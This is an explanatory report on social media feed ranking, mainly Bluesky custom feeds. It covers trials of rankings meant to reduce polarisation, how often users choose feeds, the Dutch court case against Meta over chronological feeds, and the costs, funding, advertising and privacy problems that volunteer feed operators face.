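Of the 2,000 people who enrolled, 1,834 opened their assigned feed and 1,475 took part long enough to count. Dropout ranged from 17.2% on the diversified extremity feed to 21.8% on the chronological one, a difference that could be due to chance. Bluesky's users lean left. Activity on the network grew more than tenfold between August and December 2024, and newcomers expressed slightly more outrage than earlier users, so the larger effects after the election may not be entirely due to the election.

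### Five rankings on Facebook, Reddit and X

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested more rankings on more people. The team invited researchers to submit ideas for rankings that might improve relations between political groups. An expert panel judged the entries, and the team tested three of them along with two rankings of its own.

The 9,386 participants installed an extension in their desktop browser. When one of them opened Facebook, Reddit or X, the extension sent the top 30 to 50 items to the researchers' server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of the five rankings or to a control group, whose 2,729 members kept the platforms' usual order. The trial ran for six months, from September 2024 to February 2025.

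| Ranking | People | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | 1,312 | Raised posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | 1,400 | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on people's identity and moral outrage |
| Challenging Stereotypes | 1,391 | Replaced political posts with ones that went against stereotypes, such as liberals taking a conservative position |
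| Diverse Approval | 1,433 | Replaced posts on political and social issues with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to value |
| Add News | 1,444 | Added news on subjects that matched the user's feed, from 95 credible outlets with varied politics |

The main outcome was affective polarisation, or how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. The researchers measured it partly with a "feeling thermometer", on which people rate each party from 0 to 100. Someone who rates their own party 80 and the other 20 has a gap of 60 degrees.

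As they had planned before the trial, Stray and colleagues combined the five rankings and compared them with the control group. The thermometer gap shrank by about 1.5 degrees. In the United States, the gap has grown by an average of 0.6 degrees a year over recent decades, so this reverses about two and a half years of growth. Their full index, which also includes questions about social distance, fell by 0.027 standard deviations, a very small change for any one person. When analysed separately, the Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic and Add News rankings significantly reduced polarisation.

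Averaged over the five rankings, daily active use fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, and rose by about 19 seconds on X. The claim in the paper's subtitle, less polarisation "without Sacrificing Engagement", fits the result for X better than the results for Facebook and Reddit.

Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on social media than the control group. This counts against the claim that alternative rankings serve users better, and it contrasts with the greater enjoyment that Brady and colleagues found. A ranking may improve relations between political groups but be slightly less pleasant to use. The two trials also used different baselines, as Brady and colleagues compared their feed with an engagement feed they had built themselves, while the Challenge compared its rankings with ones that large companies had refined for years.

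The rankings had no detectable effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy for the other side or support for political violence. Stray and colleagues expect that polarisation would fall more if a platform adopted such a ranking for everyone, because people would adapt their posts to it and it would also work on phones. That is plausible, but the trial could not test it. Stray has since applied the Challenge's findings in MySky.

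The extension built on a technique from a shorter trial on X, reported in *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi and colleagues, 2024; published in *Science* in 2025). In that trial, a language model read each participant's feed as it loaded, and a browser extension moved polarising posts down. After ten days, participants' ratings on the feeling thermometer had changed by 2.1 degrees.

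### Turning X's algorithm on and off

These results surprised some people because a set of large experiments had found nothing similar. In studies of the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta gave some Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed. In other experiments, they removed reshared posts, showed fewer posts from like-minded sources or removed political advertisements. Stray and colleagues report that none of these changes had a detectable effect on polarisation. However, one of Brady and colleagues' reviewers noted that people given the chronological feed spent much less time on both platforms.

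People in the Meta studies had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment began. If it had already influenced their politics, turning it off might have made no difference. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) tested this on X in two simultaneous experiments, switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological feed and off for people who had been using the algorithmic one. The sample was 4,965 active users in the United States, who kept their assigned feed for about seven weeks in 2023 (Nature Asia, 2026).

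Switching the algorithm on made people use X more and moved some of their opinions to the right. According to *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as inflation, immigration and crime, and 5.5 points more likely to consider the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) adds that opinions on the war in Ukraine moved in the same direction.

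Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect in the other direction. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this to the accounts people followed. The algorithm showed people posts by conservative activists, and some followed those activists and kept following them after it was switched off.

An algorithmic feed can still affect what users see after they switch to a chronological one, because they keep following accounts it introduced to them. Suppose Ben follows 100 accounts that each post once a day. An algorithmic feed then introduces him to five activists who each post 20 times a day, and he follows them. When he switches to a chronological feed, the activists supply 100 of his 200 daily posts.

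The same thing could happen on Bluesky. Someone who tries a custom feed for a month and then removes it still follows any accounts they added because of it. Posts from those accounts keep appearing in their Following feed, so removing the custom feed does not restore the Following feed they had before.

The difference may also exist because people already on the chronological feed were easier to influence than those on the algorithmic one, perhaps since the algorithm's posts were newer to them. The experiment randomised whose feed changed within each group, but not which group people started in.

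The experiment detected no change in which party people identified with. The University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, suggests that opinions on current issues can shift in weeks, while deeper political identities take much longer to change.

### Why the results differ

Results differ partly because researchers changed different things. Switching to a chronological feed changes nearly the whole feed. It removes some angry posts that an algorithm would promote, but also some friendly or informative ones, and people may use the platform less. These effects can cancel out. Piccardi and colleagues argue that earlier trials gave mixed results because they did not directly target the content that polarises people. In their own trial, they moved only the posts they suspected of polarising people.

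The Challenge supports this argument only in part. One of its two successful rankings moved toxic posts down the feed, but the other, Add News, added news articles without removing anything. Hostile posts are therefore probably not the only part of a feed that affects how people see the other party.

The effect of a new ranking also depends on the feed it replaces, as the experiment on X showed. The Challenge's rankings were improvements over feeds that companies had designed for engagement. A Bluesky user whose main feed shows posts from followed accounts in chronological order might gain less from a calmer ranking.

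The longer trial did not have a larger effect. The ten-day trial changed thermometer scores by 2.1 degrees, and the six-month trial changed them by 1.5. The two trials used different rankings, though, and neither measured effects over several years.

Small trials can also miss real effects. Brady and colleagues first planned to make people's own hostility towards the other party a main outcome. A reviewer pointed out that the planned trial could only detect changes of at least about 0.10 standard deviations, while one of the larger effects in earlier research was 0.03 to 0.06. The researchers replaced that outcome with perceptions of hostility. A trial of 2,000 people would probably have missed the Challenge's effect of 0.027, so finding no change in participants' opinions on Bluesky does not conflict with it.

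### Assigned and chosen rankings

In all of these trials, the researchers decided which ranking each person got. The results are good evidence that rankings affect people, but they do not show what happens when people choose their own.

The average effect measured in a randomised trial can't by itself predict the effect of an optional feed, because it doesn't show who would choose the feed. Suppose a calmer feed would reduce the thermometer gap by 3 degrees for the half of users who argue about politics and have no effect on the other half. A trial that assigned the feed at random would find an average reduction of 1.5 degrees. If the feed were optional and only users who argue about politics chose it, the reduction would be 3 degrees for each of them. If only users from the other half chose it, it would have no effect.

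Choosing a feed may also change how people respond to it. Brady and colleagues didn't tell participants the purpose of each feed, whereas someone who adds a feed for constructive posts knows what to expect and may enjoy it more. Participants also had to keep their feed for eight weeks, while people who choose one can drop it at any time. Most of those who quit in the first week would miss a benefit that takes a month to appear.

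None of these trials randomised whether users were offered a choice of feed. Brady and colleagues came closest, since they told participants that they could keep their feed after the study. The number who kept it would be informative, but by then participants had used that feed for two months and had not compared it with the other two.

Researchers could test the effect of choice directly by giving a random half of the participants a menu of feeds and leaving the others with the default. They would then have to compare everyone who received the menu, including people who ignored it, with everyone who did not. Comparing only those who switched feeds with those who didn't would mix the effect of the new feed with whatever made people want to switch.

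A third group could help separate the effect of choosing a feed from the effect of the feed itself. Each person in it would receive a feed chosen by a similar person in the first group. If the people who chose their feeds were happier than those who were assigned the same ones, the choice itself would have had some benefit.

Such a trial would have to be large. If 20% of the people with a menu switched to a feed that reduced their thermometer gap by 3 degrees, the whole group's average gap would fall by only 0.6 degrees. The required sample grows with the inverse square of the effect, so detecting 0.6 degrees as reliably as the Challenge detected 1.5 would take about six times as many participants, or nearly 59,000 people. About that many people used MySky each day in August 2026.

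## Whether users choose, and whether choosing serves them

The claim that choosing a ranking serves users depends on five things being true of an ordinary user like Ben:

1. He knows that other feeds exist.
2. He can tell which one suits him.
3. He switches to it and keeps using it.
4. He is better off, by his own considered judgement.
5. His choice does not harm anyone else.

Custom feeds benefit few people if few know about them, can judge them or bother to switch. Suppose half of 1,000 users know about custom feeds, half of those find one that suits them, and 40% of those keep using it. Then 100 people benefit and the rest are unaffected. Choosing feeds that are bad for users or for others is a worse problem than low uptake, because every additional switch does more damage.

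### How many people use a custom feed

Spacecowboy counted about 72,000 daily users of For You in April 2026, and AT Protocol puts MySky's daily users at over 60,000 in September. About 1 million accounts like something on Bluesky each day, which Spacecowboy calls the best available proxy for active users. Dividing by bskycheck's count of active accounts, or by Similarweb's estimate of the app's daily audience, gives lower shares:

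| Daily audience of Bluesky | For You | MySky |
|---|---|---|
| 1 million accounts that like something | 7.2% | 6.0% |
| 1.43 million active accounts | 5.0% | 4.2% |
| 3 million app users | 2.4% | 2.0% |

These shares are rough. The 72,000 figure for For You covers people who load the feed, so it includes someone who reads it and likes nothing, while the 1 million does not. The app can also load custom feeds in advance, which can inflate the audience of any of them. The counts come from different months, in a year when activity on Bluesky was falling. Adding the two feeds' shares would double-count anyone who uses both.

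The table covers only two of about 100,000 custom feeds, so the share of people who use any custom feed is probably higher than For You's share alone. But people who use a custom feed may still use the default as well, for example by opening both For You and Discover on the same day. Bluesky can tell how many people open only its two default feeds, but it does not seem to have published the number, and outsiders can't work it out from the firehose.

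For You therefore reaches somewhere between one in forty and one in fourteen of Bluesky's daily users. Its users make about 22 requests a day each, so many of them evidently read a lot of it. That reach is large for a hobbyist's feed that spread with little help from the app, but small for a system that is supposed to change what people in general see.

### Controls on the large platforms

People rarely use feed controls on other networks either. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports on a workshop where several platforms shared their experience. Most said that no more than a few percent of their users used any ranking control other than following accounts. The paper also cites 2022 research on Twitter, which put the share of users who had opted out of the algorithmic feed at 1% to 10%.

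People may leave a control alone because they are content, don't know about it or find it too much trouble. An internal Meta document from 2021, also cited in the paper, helps to separate these reasons. When people had to opt in to hiding like counts, 0.72% did so. When Meta hid the counts by default, 35% left them hidden, which implies that 65% turned them back on. If the two groups were alike, under 1% of people cared enough to hide the counts, about 65% cared enough to restore them, and about 34% kept whichever setting they were given.

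Defaults are powerful, but most people who disliked this one did change it. Low use of a feed control could then mean that most people have no strong objection to their feed, or that they have not found the control. One platform increased the use of its controls up to tenfold with measures such as prompting people and making the controls easier to find, so some people who had not been using the controls had not already considered and rejected them.

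Many people also try to influence their feeds without opening the settings. Participants in *Beyond Explicit and Implicit* (2025) lingered on posts, refreshed the feed and followed accounts to change their recommendations, and some talked about a subject aloud, hoping the platform was listening. Few browsed the page of accounts they followed. Twelve stopped using a platform or moved to another when its recommendations became repetitive or no longer matched their interests. These people care what is in their feed, but a count of who uses the controls would miss what they do about it.

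Bluesky may do better than the large platforms here, because it shows feeds as tabs at the top of the screen rather than as settings. Greenwood and Garg also suggest that its users are already familiar with the idea of choosing an algorithm. But there is no good survey of how many Bluesky users know they can add a feed.

### The right to a feed without profiling

European law now limits how tedious a platform can make switching between feeds. Article 38 of the Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to offer at least one feed that does not use profiling, which means predicting a person's interests from their personal data. A chronological feed of followed accounts would satisfy it. The article does not say which feed should be the default, so a platform can comply even if nearly everyone stays on the profiled one. Bluesky is too small for Article 38 to apply.

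In 2025 Bits of Freedom, a Dutch digital rights group, took Meta to court over how Facebook and Instagram offered their chronological feeds. *We filed a complaint against Meta* (Bits of Freedom, 2025) objected that users could not set the chronological feed as their default. *Ineffective by design* (Fabbri, 2026) reports that the group also argued that the option was hard to find and that choosing it removed essential functions from the interface. The profiled feed returned whenever users reopened the app, and even when they moved between its sections.

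On 2 October 2025 the Amsterdam District Court ruled that Meta had violated Article 38 and Article 27(3), which covers switching between feeds. It found that making people choose repeatedly "leads to choice fatigue" and also conflicts with Article 25, the act's ban on manipulative design. The court ordered Meta to remember a user's choice after the app closes and to make the option easy to reach, or pay €100,000 a day, up to €5 million. It refused some requests, which according to CADE's *Amsterdam court orders Meta to make no-profiling feeds easy to choose* included "Profiled" labels on screens and compulsory pop-ups.

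Meta had told the court the changes would take at least six to twelve months, but it made them on 6 January 2026, about three months after the ruling. On 10 March the Amsterdam Court of Appeal's *Meta Ireland vs Bits of Freedom* (2026) upheld the orders and doubled the maximum penalty to €10 million. By then Meta had withdrawn its main objections from the appeal, although it still denies breaking the law and plans to argue this in full proceedings. Both rulings came from a fast-track procedure and are provisional. Meta has since appealed to the Dutch Supreme Court. In August, Bits of Freedom's *Vanaf nu is de keuze aan jou, niet aan Meta* (2026) reported that Meta seemed to be complying with all the orders.

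The case shows why low take-up is not a reliable sign that people do not want a choice. Before January, a Dutch user who preferred the chronological feed had to select it again every time they opened the app, so the number of people using it at any moment would have greatly understated how many wanted it. The missing functions cause a similar problem, because someone who goes back to the profiled feed may want those functions rather than the ranking. The Court of Appeal did not rule on this point, since Bits of Freedom had not attached a claim to it.

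No public figures show whether many Dutch users have switched since January. After the first ruling, the law firm DLA Piper (2025) asked whether the profiled feed might remain more popular anyway, and Fabbri ended with much the same question nine months later. The European Commission has been looking for contractors to study how often people use such options. Meta could probably answer the question already. About 4% of users kept the old design until at least mid-March, officially so that the company could deal with bugs. If Meta picked them at random, comparing them with everyone else would show how many more people use a chronological feed when the app remembers their choice.

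The audits that the act requires are unlikely to settle this. *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) found that YouTube's auditors had checked that changing the options changed the recommendations, while TikTok's could not get enough evidence to confirm this for the whole period. Neither audit examined whether users understood the options or noticed the difference. European Digital Rights (EDRi), an association of campaign groups, considers YouTube's option a violation and complained in March that it was counter-intuitive and hard to reach (EDRi, 2026).

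### Judging whether a feed suits you

Users can see little of how most custom feeds work, but they can judge a feed without understanding it by reading it for a few days and seeing whether they like it. Trying a feed on Bluesky is free and easy to undo.

It is harder to work out why a feed is disappointing. Adam Wiggins, who tried the existing feeds before building his own, thought Following went stale quickly, Discover was too random, and For You gave too much weight to the accounts he followed, although For You ignores whom people follow. He may have noticed a real pattern, because people often like the same posts as the accounts they follow, but unfollowing accounts would not have fixed it directly. If someone who writes his own ranking model can misread a feed in this way, most users probably do too.

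More settings do not necessarily help users. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) points out that each additional value a user can adjust gives them finer control but may make it harder to tell whether the feed has done what they asked. A user who raises "curiosity" and "humour" and lowers "politics" will get some posts that satisfy only two of these three preferences.

Trying a feed helps users judge whether it is interesting, but it is a poor way to find out how the feed affects their view of the world. In the trial of three Bluesky feeds, the ranking changed what people believed about other users' attitudes, and nobody can tell from their own screen that they have started to misjudge strangers.

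### Who stayed with Paper Skygest

Paper Skygest, the feed of posts about academic papers, has the most detailed public record of how people start using a custom feed and whether they keep using it. Greenwood and Garg launched it on 10 March 2025 with a post on Bluesky and did not advertise it or pay anyone to use it. Over the next six months, an average of 1,029 people used it each day and 1,614 each week. The daily average rose from 889 in April to 1,147 in August. In an average week, about 810 people, or half of the weekly users, opened it on at least five days.

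About half of the users mostly stopped opening the feed after their first week. The rest opened it nearly as often in week 16 as in week 2. This analysis left out anyone with five or fewer visits, so more than half of all visitors must have given up quickly. Some of the steady use may also be preloading of pinned feeds that users no longer read.

Greenwood and Garg also compared people's likes in the week before they first opened the feed and the week after. They included 796 users who had already been liking both research posts and other posts. On average, each liked 0.56 more research posts in the second week (95% confidence interval 0.33 to 0.78). Likes in general might have risen because people were spending more time on Bluesky, so the researchers also measured the proportion of likes that went to research posts, which rose by 3.5 percentage points (1.9 to 5.0).

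These changes are small and in the direction users presumably wanted. But the people in the comparison chose both the feed and when to start using it. An economist who adds a research feed in the week of a big conference would probably have liked more papers that week anyway, and comparing research with other posts does not correct for this. A randomised trial would correct for it, for example by making a random half of new users wait a week before the feed started working. The enthusiastic comments that Greenwood and Garg quote have the same limitation, since people who were bored by the feed had little reason to post about it.

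Self-selection weakens the evidence, but it is also how choice is meant to benefit users. Suppose 100 people try a feed, and each week of use adds 2 points of satisfaction for 50 of them and subtracts 1 point for the other 50. If everyone has to stay for 16 weeks, the total gain is 50 × 32 − 50 × 16 = 800 points. If those who dislike it leave after a week, the total is 50 × 32 − 50 × 1 = 1,550. Being able to leave nearly doubles the benefit, even though the feed is the same. However, a survey in week 16 would reach only the satisfied half and show an average gain of 2 points a week, while a trial that assigned the feed to everyone would show 0.5.

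Half of Paper Skygest's users left, but this is a failure only if the feed suited them. People are likely to leave a feed that does not suit them if it is boring, but much less likely to leave if it is absorbing and bad for them.

### What people click and what they say they want

People often ask for informative, high-quality posts and then click on something else. Much of the hope for user choice comes from this mismatch. Ravi Iyer, a platform design researcher quoted by Tech and Social Cohesion, calls what people say they want "what they want to want".

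*Alexandria* (2025) tested a browser extension that re-ranked people's feeds by values they picked from a library. Participants chose priorities that hardly any engagement ranking would produce. They often raised values such as knowledge (72%), usefulness (57%) and wisdom (55%), and often lowered others such as spam, reposts and bots (43%).

Clicks can misrepresent what users want. People react to provocative posts they would rather not have seen. They also like friends' posts out of kindness, as Wiggins noticed in *A Bluesky feed for one* (2026) once his feed started learning from his likes. And they can react only to posts they see. Paper Skygest's users were four times as likely to like the post at the top of the feed as one that never got higher than fifth place. The feed is chronological, so ranking by appeal does not explain the difference, although some people may have opened the feed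 just after a friend posted. An engagement ranking that treats such likes purely as signs of preference will partly be learning from where it placed posts earlier.

What people say they want is also an imperfect guide. Someone may tell researchers they want wisdom because it sounds better than gossip, and a person who relaxes with silly videos after work is not necessarily making a mistake. The sensible standard is whether people would still endorse a feed after using it for a while, which neither clicks nor questionnaires measure on their own.

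Choosing a feed can narrow the gap between what people want and what they click on, because they usually add a feed when they are thinking about what they want, then see its posts later, when they are tired and less selective. Paper Skygest works this way, since it shows posts about papers regardless of what else its users like. For You ranks by likes, so it can reproduce the gap even though users chose it deliberately. MySky lets users set the balance between engagement and constructiveness. All of these feeds sit side by side in the same bar, so a user who has pinned a research feed can still swipe to a more exciting one every evening.

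A better feed might not make people feel much better overall. At the ranking workshop, platforms that had surveyed users about their general satisfaction agreed that most ranking changes had no detectable effect on it. When Facebook changed its ranking in 2018 to favour "meaningful social interactions", the number of people who reported the highest level of satisfaction rose by 0.5%. Facebook imposed that change on everyone, and a feed that people chose themselves could matter more to them. But the randomised trials also give little reason to expect large gains, since one found slightly greater enjoyment and another found slightly worse experiences.

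Having a choice might please people even if the feed is no better. In interviews with young adults for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026), those most satisfied with their news feeds also felt they controlled them. One said "I and I alone curate my own feed and content". Dissatisfied participants thought the algorithm had its own agenda. The interviews can't show whether feeling in control makes people satisfied or a good feed makes them feel in control. The trade site Social Media Today more cynically describes feed settings as mostly "a reassurance" that people like to have but seldom use. Reassurance has some value, but a platform could provide it with a slider that barely changes the feed.

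### The effort of choosing

Most people open a social media app to be entertained. Zhou and colleagues observe that setting up a feed, and adjusting it as one's interests change, fits badly with that purpose. They also cite a concern that replacing one central algorithm with a market of algorithms could leave users confused and tired of making decisions. That concern remains when the catalogue holds about 100,000 feeds, many of them neglected.

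However, choosing a feed is less work than building one. A user who pins a gardening feed lets someone who enjoys finding gardening posts do the searching, and need not think about it again unless the feed gets worse. Zhou and colleagues see promise in this middle position between the platform deciding everything and the user having to decide everything. People who never choose a feed still have the default, Discover, so they lose nothing unless the company expects people to leave Discover and neglects it as a result.

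The evidence for fatigue is better for detailed controls. Wiggins gave up on hand-written filters because they took too much work to maintain, and built a feed that learns from his behaviour. He then used Bluesky three times as much, but he is one person and was testing his own invention. When Goyal and colleagues gave ten people the fullest version of PILOT, nine used the simple buttons on each post and only four wrote a request in their own words. Some participants did not want full control, and one liked the idea of "maybe 10% of the algorithm not really listening to me".

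Choosing might take less effort if users could tell a language model what they want, as some people at the 2024 workshop expected. Others doubted that users who ignore a button would write whole sentences. Attie and similar tools have since made such requests possible on Bluesky, but the doubt remains reasonable.

### Feeds that harm their users or other people

Some people will choose feeds that are bad for them. Diet videos are harmless to most viewers, but a feed full of them could be dangerous for someone with an eating disorder, who may be especially likely to add it. Being able to remove the feed is little protection, because the people it harms find it hard to stop watching. Ranking by engagement can also produce such a feed, without the user asking for it, but a large platform can change that ranking for everyone. To deal with custom diet feeds, Bluesky would have to find each harmful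 one among tens of thousands of feeds and decide whether its posts broke any rule.

A user's choice of feed can also affect people who had no part in it. Zhou and colleagues note that people often contribute to a feed unknowingly, because their posts happen to match its keywords. A feed that gathers posts by members of a minority helps them find one another, but it could equally help people who want to harass them. Those whose posts appear in the feed may never learn that it exists. Blocks still apply in custom feeds, but they only stop people the poster already knows about.

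Political harm is harder to assess. A person who picks the angriest feed available may enjoy it and let it affect how they vote, argue and post. In the trials, using a different ranking for months changed hostility between parties only slightly, so one person's choice of feed probably does little damage. However, people who seek out an angry feed may be more susceptible to it than the average participant, and they are also the most likely to write the posts that appear in other people's feeds.

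## Who builds and pays for feeds, and what data they receive

Most custom feeds depend on volunteers, who write the rules, keep out spam and often pay the bills themselves. The 24 operators who spoke to Zhou and colleagues had different ideas of what a feed is for, and those ideas largely determine how much work they do.

### Utilities and communities

Some operators treat a feed as a utility that delivers posts on a subject. They set up the rules, then mostly leave the feed alone, and they judge it by whether it finds good, relevant posts. One of these operators runs a news feed that gives people access to articles behind paywalls.

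Other operators want the people who use a feed to meet each other. They welcome newcomers, deal with disputes and post in the feed themselves. One compared the job to a librarian's, making sure that people aren't yelling and that they put the books back. The operator of a board game feed explained that even a plain keyword rule can bring people together. If someone who has never heard of the feed posts about wanting to learn the game, the post appears there and the regulars can invite them in.

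Feed operators can handle spam more easily than misbehaviour by community members. One operator can block a spammer in about a second, and also filters out sellers who put the ten most popular hashtags on every post. Another removes a misbehaving member's posts from the feed, talks to the member and can reverse the removal later. This operator prefers that approach to the permanent removals used in Twitter communities.

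Zhou and colleagues classify 20 of the 24 operators as community builders and four as providers of a utility. Across the whole network, most operators are probably utility providers, since about two thirds of feeds contain no recent post by their own operator. Community builders may be more willing to talk to researchers, so the interviews describe the most committed operators better than the typical one.

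All the operators said they rarely get feedback. Bluesky users can't write to an operator through the feed, so operators ask for comments under a pinned post, on the chat service Discord or through a form. The feed-building tools supply some figures, such as daily users on Graze or feed loads on SkyFeed. One operator said these figures made no difference unless they dropped suddenly. Even then, the operator would not know from the figures what had gone wrong.

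Operators do all this as a hobby, and some find it hard to keep going when a feed stops growing. They disagree about whether Bluesky owes them more help. One complained that nobody from the company had ever contacted them, while another wanted more support but liked the company's idea that people should build things for themselves. One of the two developers of feed-building tools interviewed by Zhou and colleagues agreed to store posts for more than seven days because so many operators wanted it, but said "I hate this feature because it makes my life harder."

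### What it costs to run a feed

The published running costs differ enormously:

| Service | Monthly cost | Audience |
|---|---|---|
| For You, on a home computer | About $30 | 72,000 people a day |
| For You, if it used a similar rented server | $245 | The same |
| The Astrosky Ecosystem's astronomy feeds | About €40 | Over 20,000 people a month |
| The full MySky system | Thousands of dollars | Over 60,000 people a day |

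For You's $30 consists of about $20 for electricity, $7 for a small rented server that passes requests to the home computer, and $3 for domain names. The $30 excludes the computer, which Spacecowboy already used for games. Renting an equivalent machine would cost about eight times as much as the $30. If MySky costs $2,000 a month, the least that "thousands" can mean, it costs about eight times as much as renting that machine.

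The second difference comes from how each system handles posts. For You never analyses their text. It stores each like as a few numbers that identify the post, the person and the time, and keeps almost everything it needs in the computer's memory. MySky analyses and indexes every post on the network as it appears, which according to AT Protocol makes the full system so expensive. It has to do this however many people read the feed. Once the index exists, another feed can use it at little extra cost, and the project recommends that most developers call its service rather than run their own copy.

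For You's costs depend more on its audience, but even at busy times it uses only about 37% of its computer's processor. Spacecowboy estimates that a version of the calculation that needs less computing power could serve every active Bluesky user from the same computer, though the feed has not had to handle nearly that many people.

Tools that host feeds for other people have costs that rise with the number of feeds as well as the number of readers, because they have to check new posts against the rules of every feed, even one with two readers. Graze's database table for tracking which posts appear in which feeds has about 20 billion records.

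The tool developer who disliked storing old posts had about 150 sponsors, whose donations once paid for most of the servers. A $1,000 grant from Bluesky covered a couple of months. When the network grew quickly around the US elections, donations no longer covered the cost. Zhou and colleagues do not name the tool, but SkyFeed's developer publicly described similar difficulties in March 2026. In April, the competing services SkyFeed, Graze and Bluesky Feed Creator jointly appealed for support. Spacecowboy turns down donations and asks people to support these services instead, as they need the money more.

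These figures don't include anyone's time. If an operator spent five hours a month on a feed and valued that time at $20 an hour, the labour would cost $100, more than three times For You's bill.

### Donations, subscriptions and advertisements

Donations can pay for a small service. The Astrosky Ecosystem calculated that it could cover its hosting if 0.05% of its monthly visitors, or about ten people, each gave the price of a coffee. Donations are less likely to work for a general hosting tool, because it has to pay for thousands of feeds and most of their readers never see its name.

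Bluesky Feed Creator charges a subscription for advanced features, such as translation and extra ways of collecting posts. Some feed operators fund their subscriptions through donation links and say they keep none of the money. Graze lets operators charge readers. FediForum's *graze.social* lists private subscriber feeds that work with Patreon, a site where people pay creators.

Graze plans to fund free feed hosting mainly through advertising. *Last Week in Bluesky* (2025) reported in January that the company expected to host 90–95% of feeds for free and take a cut when operators sold sponsored posts. Silicon Florist's *Graze continues to innovate on Bluesky engagement* describes an early trial in which Graze placed one of its own posts at random on the first page of a news feed for 24 hours. Operators can now set a price for a sponsored post, and Graze gives them 70% of the revenue. MediaPost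 reported a price of $1 per 1,000 showings at a time when 200 feeds carried advertisements.

The operator of one of the largest news feeds on Bluesky told Zhou and colleagues that advertising had earned the feed an estimated $2,000–$3,000 in a year. At the price MediaPost reported, advertisements would have to be shown roughly 3 to 4 million times to earn that much. The operator gave about half of the money to projects that develop the AT Protocol. The operator approves every advertisement personally and keeps them to about 2% of posts. Each carries a hashtag that readers can mute to hide the advertising.

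Graze tells operators in *Own Your Algorithm* that they can "start earning from day one", and has written that its model lets ordinary people make a living. The news feed earns at most $250 a month, which would pay For You's bills several times over but is not enough to live on, and most feeds have a much smaller audience.

One advertisement a day would not pay for a system like MySky either. If each of its 60,000 daily users saw one, that would be 1.8 million views a month. At $1 per 1,000 views, advertisers would pay $1,800, and the operator's 70% share would be $1,260. MySky would need to find enough advertisers and either show more advertisements or charge more for them.

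Graze argues that its advertisements are unusually effective, but the campaign it cites is weak evidence of how well an ordinary advertisement would do. Graze spent $400 on a campaign for US public broadcasting and raised $671, a return of 168%, compared with a benchmark of 48% for charities on Facebook. At the reported cost of $30.76 per donation, the money came from only 13 donations. The campaign also ran just after Congress had withdrawn $1.1 billion from public broadcasters, which gave sympathetic readers a particular reason to donate.

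Operators also disagree about whether to sell advertising. Many felt uncomfortable making money from other people's work, especially in art feeds, but accepted advertising that covered server costs. Others thought that operators were entitled to "a couple of bucks" for their time, and that the advertisers were often independent authors and artists whom the community would want to support anyway.

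The artists' complaint is reasonable, because a keyword feed can collect their pictures without their knowledge and they get no share of the 70%. Large platforms also sell advertising beside users' posts, but people who post there at least know which company is doing it. Competition may limit what operators can charge for. One operator pointed out that if a feed only matches a few hashtags, somebody else can build the same feed without advertisements. Readers could then avoid the advertisements, but the artists' work would still appear in both feeds.

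### What Discover can observe

Bluesky's own feed, Discover, has better information about its readers than any custom feed, because the company's app can send it data on private actions, such as clicks, that never appear in the firehose.

The app once sent outside feeds only "show more" and "show less" requests. A change to its code, preserved on Tangled, added public reactions, such as likes, and a record of posts seen. Likes and replies were already public, but operators can now tell which ones happened in their own feed. The record of posts seen is even more valuable, because operators training a ranking model no longer have to guess whether a person ignored a post or never saw it. The programmers called this information "crucial" for outside feeds.

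The later copy of the code on Tangled still reserves data on clicks and shares for Bluesky's own feeds. One operator with a personalised feed was therefore not quite right in telling Zhou and colleagues that Bluesky now sends the same fine-grained data that it uses for Discover.

Suppose Ben sees a post that links to a long article about cranes. He clicks the link, reads the whole article and returns to the feed without liking the post. Discover receives a record of the click, but a custom feed receives only a record that he saw the post, just as it would if he had scrolled past. If the custom feed's model learns from these records, it may show him fewer articles of the kind he reads.

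According to a comment in the code, Bluesky plans a system of permissions for outside feeds, and until then only its own feeds have full access. Permissions could let users decide which operators receive data about their clicks, a decision Bluesky's programmers currently make for everyone.

Even with full access to the data, new custom feeds would be at a disadvantage to Discover. Discover is a default feed, so it collects reactions from people who have never chosen a feed, while a new custom feed starts with none. Many operators also lack the skills to use the data. Only three of the 24 operators interviewed had built their own systems, and many of the others struggled with keyword rules.

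Some operators believed they could never match Discover. Zhou and colleagues write that decentralisation reduces recommendation quality, but they did not measure the quality of any feed. For You, which bases its recommendations on likes and reposts, became the most-liked custom feed on the network. A feed can therefore be very popular without click data, though click data might still improve it.

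### What operators learn about readers

Giving operators more data reduces readers' privacy. One of the tool developers would have preferred Bluesky not to collect the data, and worried that somebody would eventually use it for personalised advertising. Zhou and colleagues suggest that Bluesky could give operators totals, such as how many people clicked on a post, without identifying anyone. Totals would help an operator improve a feed that is the same for everybody, but would be much less useful for a personalised feed, which depends on what each reader clicked on.

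Feed operators can learn sensitive things about users just from their visits. Bluesky makes likes public but not visits to a feed. If Ben reads a feed about an illness every night and never likes anything, its operator can still record his account name and the times of his visits.

Many feed providers have good reasons to keep such records. Spacecowboy has a 200-gigabyte database of the posts that For You has returned, updated with users' likes and their "show more" and "show less" requests. The database allows experiments with the ranking and lets users look up how much they have used the feed. Graze uses its delivery records to give operators detailed statistics. Because it hosts thousands of feeds, it could also work out which of them the same person reads, which would reveal more than any single operator's records.

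Paper Skygest, the academic feed, is an example of more careful data handling. A university ethics board approved the research, and users can have their data removed and keep using the feed. A notice explains what the team collects, although Greenwood and Garg added it several months after the launch. Hobbyists have no ethics board, and Bluesky's app does not tell users what an operator stores when they pin a feed.

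Operators also control what readers see, and misuse of this control is hard to detect. An operator could put a friend's posts at the top or quietly drop posts that criticise a sponsor. Comparing feeds with another reader might not reveal this, because a generator that receives the requester's identity can return a different list to each person. The operator could even send an unmanipulated list to a researcher checking the feed.

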